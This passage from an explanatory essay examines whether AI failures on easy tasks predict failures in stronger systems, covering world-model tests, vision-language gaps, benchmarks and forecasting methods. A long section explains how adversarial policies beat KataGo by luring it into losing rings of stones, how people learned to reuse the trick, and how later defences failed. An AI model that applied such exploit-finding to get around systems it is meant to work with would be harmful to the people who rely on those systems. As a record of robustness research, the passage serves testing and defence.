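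The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer. A planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the transformer couldn't work out the mass from the planet's positions, while the simple method was given the mass directly. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with two bodies of similar mass, and the formula was still wrong.

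A similar pattern appeared in Othello, a board game. A transformer trained on lists of moves chose a legal move 99.9% of the time. But on a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating move lists that lead to the same board alike, and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. When researchers fine-tuned models to output the board, the models often produced boards that contained errors but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. The models seemed to keep only as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move.

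The low Othello scores may partly reflect the test. It gives each board a random label, so two boards that differ by a single disc can have opposite labels. A model with a good representation might reasonably treat them alike and lose points for it. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time on the more natural question of which player has more discs, compared with 75.4% for one without pretraining, so it must have learned a good deal about the board.

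*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit result came from details of the setup. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the model had to learn which positions are close together. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token embeddings with an R² of only 0.86, too imprecise to compute distances well. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the model could use.

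With only two past positions, the model has to predict approximately

next position = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)².

Gravity determines the acceleration, so a model given a short history of positions can't predict well without it. A probe recovered the force from this model with an R² of about 0.999. A model given 100 past positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. Probes recovered the shape of the ellipse from this model with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. It also predicted more accurately than the model with the shorter history.

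A model can lack Newton's law and still represent an orbit sensibly. But Liu and colleagues rely on linear probes, which don't show whether the model would use gravitational force in a new task. Vafa and colleagues' test requires the model to do that.

Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and a few of the forces, and asked them to fill in the rest. Their answers were mostly poor. But the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have known the law of gravitation and failed to recognise the problem.

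### Concepts lost between vision and language

A system can also fail even when each of its parts has the concept it needs. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this situation. They built a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B from a language model and a vision encoder that had been trained only to classify photos. They then removed a few concepts, such as pizza, umbrella and toothbrush, from the pictures and texts used to connect the two. The encoder could still classify these objects, and the language model could still write about them.

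The combined model named the withheld objects in 21.5% of test pictures (95% confidence interval: 12% to 33%), compared with 87.3% after training on the full data. In a much smaller system with 210 million parameters, the figures were 1.2% and 84.0%.

The score counts only the object's name, so it misses some of what the model could do. The model described one pizza as a large, round pie with a crust, which means much of the visual information had reached the language model. The link to the word "pizza" was missing. This is closest to a readout failure, but it happens where the vision component connects to the language model rather than at the output head.

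Gideoni and colleagues suggest that a poor match between visual and language vectors also causes many of the familiar failures. They trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different vision encoders and measured how closely each encoder matched the language model in which items it represented as similar. Versions with a closer match tended to do better on BlindTest and on Vo and colleagues' altered pictures, but the match had almost no correlation with scores on two tests of visual reasoning. These results fit the hypothesis, but the researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that improving the match reduces the failures.

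They also expect the mismatch to persist in larger models because pictures and text contain different information. As evidence, they tested analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Text models ranked the right answer in their top ten more than 75% of the time, compared with less than 45% for vision models.

This is a good reason to doubt that the two kinds of vectors will ever match completely, but a model may not need them to. To count a dog's legs, it only has to pass on the details the question depends on. The model also named most of the withheld objects after training on the full data, so broader training data can fix at least this kind of failure. Broader data will help less with things that rarely appear in captioned pictures, such as dogs with five legs.

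## Whether easy failures predict where stronger systems fail

A known failure on an easy task could support three predictions about stronger systems. The boldest is that a model that can't count mugs, for example, won't manage anything much harder. A more modest one is that the same mistakes will recur inside larger tasks and spoil them. The third is that known failures point to failures nobody has seen yet. The evidence for each is quite different.

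### Whether an easy failure sets a ceiling

Mathematical results from November 2026 are strong evidence against a general ceiling on ability. On November 20, the day Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 failed about a quarter of the families of easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, which came out four days later. Alpöge may have used a different version of Claude, but a ceiling low enough to explain these failures would have ruled out his proof.

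A model's failure at an easy task carries over to a harder one only if the harder task needs the same skill and the model has no substitute for it. Proving a theorem in Lean doesn't require looking at pictures, and a model that loses count can write out every case. Lean also rejects wrong steps, so the model can keep trying until one passes. Other tasks, such as parking, lack these advantages, so a model that misjudges the width of a gap will park badly even if it is good at mathematics.

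### Easy mistakes inside larger tasks

How much damage an easy mistake does depends on how often the task calls for the skill and whether anything catches the error. Suppose a task has k easy steps, the model gets each one wrong with probability p, and a check catches a share c of the mistakes in time to correct them. If the errors are independent, the chance that none slips through is

(1 − p(1 − c))^k.

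With 50 steps and a 2% error rate per step, the chance of finishing with no uncaught mistake is 36% without a check and 90% with a check that catches nine mistakes out of ten. The share of mistakes caught, c, is practically 1 for the logical steps of a Lean proof. It may be close to zero for counting objects in a photo, because the only check available is often another look by the same model.

In several of the earlier cases, a mistake on an easy step spoiled a harder one. The coding agent that counted the areas in a network of beads used the right formula but miscounted the beads. On *Blind-Spots-Bench*, models wrote correct programs and then miscopied the string the program was supposed to check. Qwen2.5-32B's preference for even numbers also appeared when it had to count the arguments for a software tool. But these are all short benchmark tasks, so they don't show how often such mistakes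 ruin a day's work by an agent.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) followed mistakes on easy tasks through longer runs in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. Their benchmark has 522 questions about what a picture or video clip implies but doesn't show directly, such as whether a car would fit between two parked cars, or why someone stops running after a bus. Twenty people answered 93.1% correctly. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, and 6.6% when the researchers removed the pictures and videos.

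The researchers then ran four of the models as agents on 388 of the questions, which let the models use tools to inspect the material again. Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 from 41.2% to 57.7%. The two OpenAI models gained 4.9 and 7.5 points, and GPT-6 Astra reached the highest score, 59.3%. The Claude agents typically took 57 to 72 steps per question and the OpenAI agents 14 to 18, which may partly explain why the Claude models gained more.

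Over all four models, the number of failures fell from 944 to 759. Taking another look helped with some mistakes much more than others:

| Cause of the failure | Single answer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missed an important visual cue | 154 | 110 |
| Misidentified an object, person or role | 181 | 147 |
| Misjudged size or fit | 137 | 105 |
| Misjudged which way something faced | 117 | 93 |
| Took overlap in the picture for alignment in depth | 102 | 101 |

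The last row makes sense because enlarging a flat picture doesn't add information about depth. Agents also introduced new errors, sometimes by abandoning a correct first reading after further reasoning. Their failed runs took a median of 81 steps, compared with 67 for successful ones.

The prediction that easy mistakes recur inside larger tasks therefore holds up fairly well for vision, but the questions were chosen to depend on seeing correctly. The same weakness might never matter in an office task that involves one chart and 40 emails.

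### A trick that beats superhuman Go programs

The board game Go offers a clear case of a system that is far better than people overall but fails at something they find easy. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Connected stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

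In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when their research began. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, then searches ahead through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for an evaluation of any position but had no access to the network's weights.

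The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't search. The researchers then blocked KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

They trained a new attacker against the patched version, and it found a completely different trick. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, and then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game and often notices the danger only one move before the capture. The table shows how often the new attacker won:

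| KataGo's search before each move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None, patched version | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits, patched version | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits, original version | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits, original version | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits, original version | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two win rates could be off by ten percentage points or more because they come from so few games, but more search clearly doesn't remove the weakness. The attacker loses to amateurs, who avoid the trap, so it must be beating KataGo through this one flaw rather than by playing well. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

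The trick also works on other programs. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the attacker was choosing its moves as if it were playing KataGo.

A person could adapt the attack better. One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the attacker's games and learned to repeat the trick without a computer's help. On a public server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the trick against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

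### Why the programs misjudge rings

Wang and colleagues report a hypothesis from David Wu, who created KataGo. To evaluate whether a group is safe, the network has to collect information about liberties from all along the group. In a ring, this information can travel all the way round, and the network doesn't detect that it has returned to a point already covered, so it counts the same liberties more than once. If a ring has four liberties left and the count goes round twice, the total is eight, and a group in serious danger looks safe.

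The researchers looked for traces of the flaw by comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, which either closed the ring or broke it. Activity inside the network was fairly similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few channels responded very differently. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels. This links those channels to the flaw, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice.

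Wu's later explanation is that KataGo learns by playing against itself, and rings seldom occur in those games. In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, a post about attempts to defend Go programs, he writes that the network gets enough practice at ordinary fights between large groups, but what it learns from them doesn't carry over well to rings. There are also very many kinds of ring, which differ in size, number of liberties and whether the group inside is alive. This account fits with double counting, since a network could make that error and rarely lose a training game because of it. Bhatia's puzzle model had a similar gap, because its training examples almost never started with easy boards.

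### How the defences fared

In December 2022 Wu began using hand-picked ring positions as the starting point for about 0.08% of KataGo's training games. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

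Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two others. One defence had nine rounds, in each of which a defender learned to beat the latest attacker and an attacker then learned to beat the new defender. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer. Newly trained attackers beat all three often, even when the defenders searched 65,536 visits per move:

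| Defence | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| Some training games start from ring positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All these attackers captured rings. After nine rounds, the defender won nearly all its games against the earlier attackers, but the final attacker used a slightly different ring with a small group inside it. People find the different versions about equally easy to handle.

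With enough search, the vision transformer reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. It also lost to ring attacks, so convolution can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

They also conclude that Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, which can't be inferred from the lost games. Channels in layer 26 of the original KataGo responded strongly to whether a ring was closed, so the network had at least some information about it. It may have used that information badly, which would be a computation failure.

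The defences gave some protection. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. One new attacker won 81% of games when the final defender searched with 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. A defence that makes attacks take more computing power is still worth having, but it doesn't give KataGo the general understanding that lets an amateur handle a ring of any shape.

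Another new attacker, using a trick that doesn't involve rings, won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo that searched 512 visits. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. In his comment, Wu says that the rule almost never matters and that similar shapes in ordinary games are harmless. The network's predictions in these positions don't change when the rule does. That looks like prior override, with KataGo treating an unusual position like the common one it resembles. More search fixes this mistake more easily than the ring mistake, because the problem appears only two or three moves ahead.

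KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start in each game. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), says that people in the field had thought even one win would be a success. Shin had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The article describes a calm contest over territory and mentions no captured ring. The best human player therefore needs a head start in a normal game, while someone who knows the trick has beaten KataGo after giving it nine stones. Like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that failing easy tasks limits how well a system can do on harder ones.

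### Whether anyone could have foreseen the flaw

People had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness involving rings before. The researchers didn't know about the weakness until their attacking program found it, and they hadn't specified what kind of mistake that program should look for.

Their paper lists rings alongside four other known failures of Go programs, which makes it possible to ask what someone who knew only about those four could have predicted:

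- Programs have trouble with ladders, a beginner's tactic in which one player chases another diagonally across the board. Each move is almost forced, but the outcome can depend on a stone on the far side.
- They occasionally miss that a very large group is about to be captured.
- They go wrong in a few extremely complicated openings.
- They can lose to an opponent who simply mirrors their moves, if no good move happens to break the symmetry.

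The second item comes close to predicting this failure. Rings are large groups, and if Wu is right, the error is also a miscount of liberties. Someone might have guessed that unusual large groups needed more testing. But none of the four items mentions rings or suggests that an opponent could cause the mistake in nearly every game. The second could even have been reassuring, because KataGo already had a hand-written routine that supplied its network with liberty counts. Developers had also dealt with ladders through a separate routine and with the difficult openings through extra training examples, but all three repairs addressed failures they already knew about.

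The researchers also built a position by hand that most people would find easy. Black has several separate groups and wins by connecting two of them whenever White plays between them. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. The researchers suspect that KataGo has difficulty applying this rule without a single lapse over many moves. If Black needed ten correct replies, for example, a 5% chance of error on each would make it lose about 40% of the time.

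This resembles the way small errors add up when a language model counts a long list. Knowing how one system fails can therefore suggest what to test in another. But the resemblance is clear only after someone has found both failures, and many other guesses would have seemed just as reasonable beforehand.

### Failures that different models share

If different models fail for the same reasons, studying today's models might show where the next ones will fail. The most direct evidence comes from *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, in which Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models into 11 causes. On questions that at least five models got wrong, a median of 80% of the failing models shared the same cause.

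Some agreement would arise because different questions invite different mistakes. Among questions about whether objects fit together or suit a purpose, misjudged size or fit caused 62% of failures. No cause had a larger share in any of the 11 question types, so the type of question alone is unlikely to produce a typical agreement of 80%. But an individual question may have only one likely way to go wrong. When a question asks whether a van fits through a gate, most wrong answers will come from misjudging the van or the gate. The 80% agreement may therefore be due as much to the questions as to the models.

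Models can also share a cause of failure but fail through different mechanisms. "Missed an important visual cue" could describe one model whose encoder lost the cue and another whose later layers didn't use it. Ait Hou and colleagues found this kind of difference in list counting, where the same internal change corrected far more of Qwen's errors than Gemma's.

The result is still a reason not to treat a second model's check of the first one's answer as independent. If both models misjudge the same distance, their agreement may only make the wrong answer look more certain.

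Shared failures aren't necessarily permanent. Scores on the benchmark rose from 23.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 30.5% for Opus 5 and 44.6% for Opus 5.5, and from 31.2% for GPT-6 Sol to 46.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Similarity between models of the same period doesn't show whether older models' failures predict those of newer models. A good test would take the questions that all the older models got wrong and check whether the newer models' remaining errors on them have the same causes.

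Earlier failures on easy tasks did broadly predict later ones. Errors of visual perception were the most common failures in *Humanity's First Exam*. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* attributed 53% of failures to perception, 41% to wrong inferences about things outside the picture, and only 5% to faulty reasoning, even though it excluded questions that could be answered by looking closely enough at the picture. New questions about everyday scenes were hard for models, as the earlier failures suggested, but failures with clocks and extra legs gave little reason to expect that social situations would be the weakest area for 21 of the 25 models.

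Reviewers kept 522 of the 3,466 questions written for the benchmark. Their criteria didn't depend on which questions models got wrong, so the scores don't have the bias of benchmarks built from known errors.

### Forecasting where a model will fail

Most users see a model do one task and guess how it will do on another. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan, 2024) draws on about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people change their expectations about one question after seeing the answer to another. People changed their expectations in consistent ways, but models' abilities often didn't match those expectations. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them.

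This is possible because visible errors protect users. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs 20. A weak model makes so many obvious mistakes that nobody relies on it, so it does no harm. A stronger model earns people's trust with difficult questions, and they also give it a task on which it is right 90% of the time. The average result is then

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1,

which is worse than not using a model at all. Someone who has watched a model prove a theorem may be especially likely to make this mistake when they ask it to count stock from a photo.

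A simple alternative is to ask how difficult people find each question. Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024), with several generations of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on tasks that included addition and anagrams. Questions that were easier for people were generally easier for the models too, so human difficulty has some predictive value. But even the larger models weren't reliably right on any range of easy questions. The newer models also declined fewer questions, instead giving plausible wrong answers that people checking them often missed.

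Those models are now old, and the best models of late 2026 get most easy questions right. Their remaining errors still fit the pattern, since models are unlikely to miss questions that people find easy but still can.

A more detailed method breaks difficulty into parts. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced ADeLe, a set of 18 scales for what a question demands. They cover such things as attention, logical reasoning, specialist knowledge and how unusual the question is. A language model rates each question using written descriptions of the levels. The researchers then compare these ratings with a model's past answers to estimate its ability on each scale. In simplified form, for a single scale,

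P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(ability − demand))),

where s sets how quickly success falls as demand rises. When demand equals ability, the chance of success is 50%.

A separate program uses the ratings on all the scales to predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly. In tests on 15 language models, its predictions were more accurate than those based only on the questions' text, and the advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks not used to build it. ADeLe is a better basis for forecasting than a collection of famous failures because it uses the model's successes as well as its errors and gives a probability for each new question.

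The method can still go wrong when its scales leave out what makes a question hard for models. For example, counting ten common words and counting eleven should get nearly the same ratings, but Qwen2.5-32B always counted ten correctly and nearly always miscounted eleven. The scale that rates how unusual a question is might work better on a famous puzzle that someone has made trivial, if the rating model detects the change. The original tasks all involve language, so they don't cover pictures, which cause most of the best models' remaining errors on easy questions.

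Ratings would probably have missed the flaw in KataGo too. Amateurs judge rings correctly, so a ring would look easy for a program that beats professionals. An average over ordinary games would have accurately predicted results in other ordinary games, where rings are rare, but not in games against an opponent who makes rings on purpose.

Searching for failures with a second AI system covers that case better, and Jain and colleagues' question-writing model did the same for pictures. The computation needed varies widely. The attacker that beat the original KataGo took about 14% of KataGo's training computation, and one attacker that often beat the nine-round defender at low search needed less than 5% of that defender's. But a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. One attack on the nine-round defender stalled at a 4% win rate with 4,096 visits, which could have suggested that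 the defender was nearly safe, but another attacker won 42% of games at 16 times as much search.
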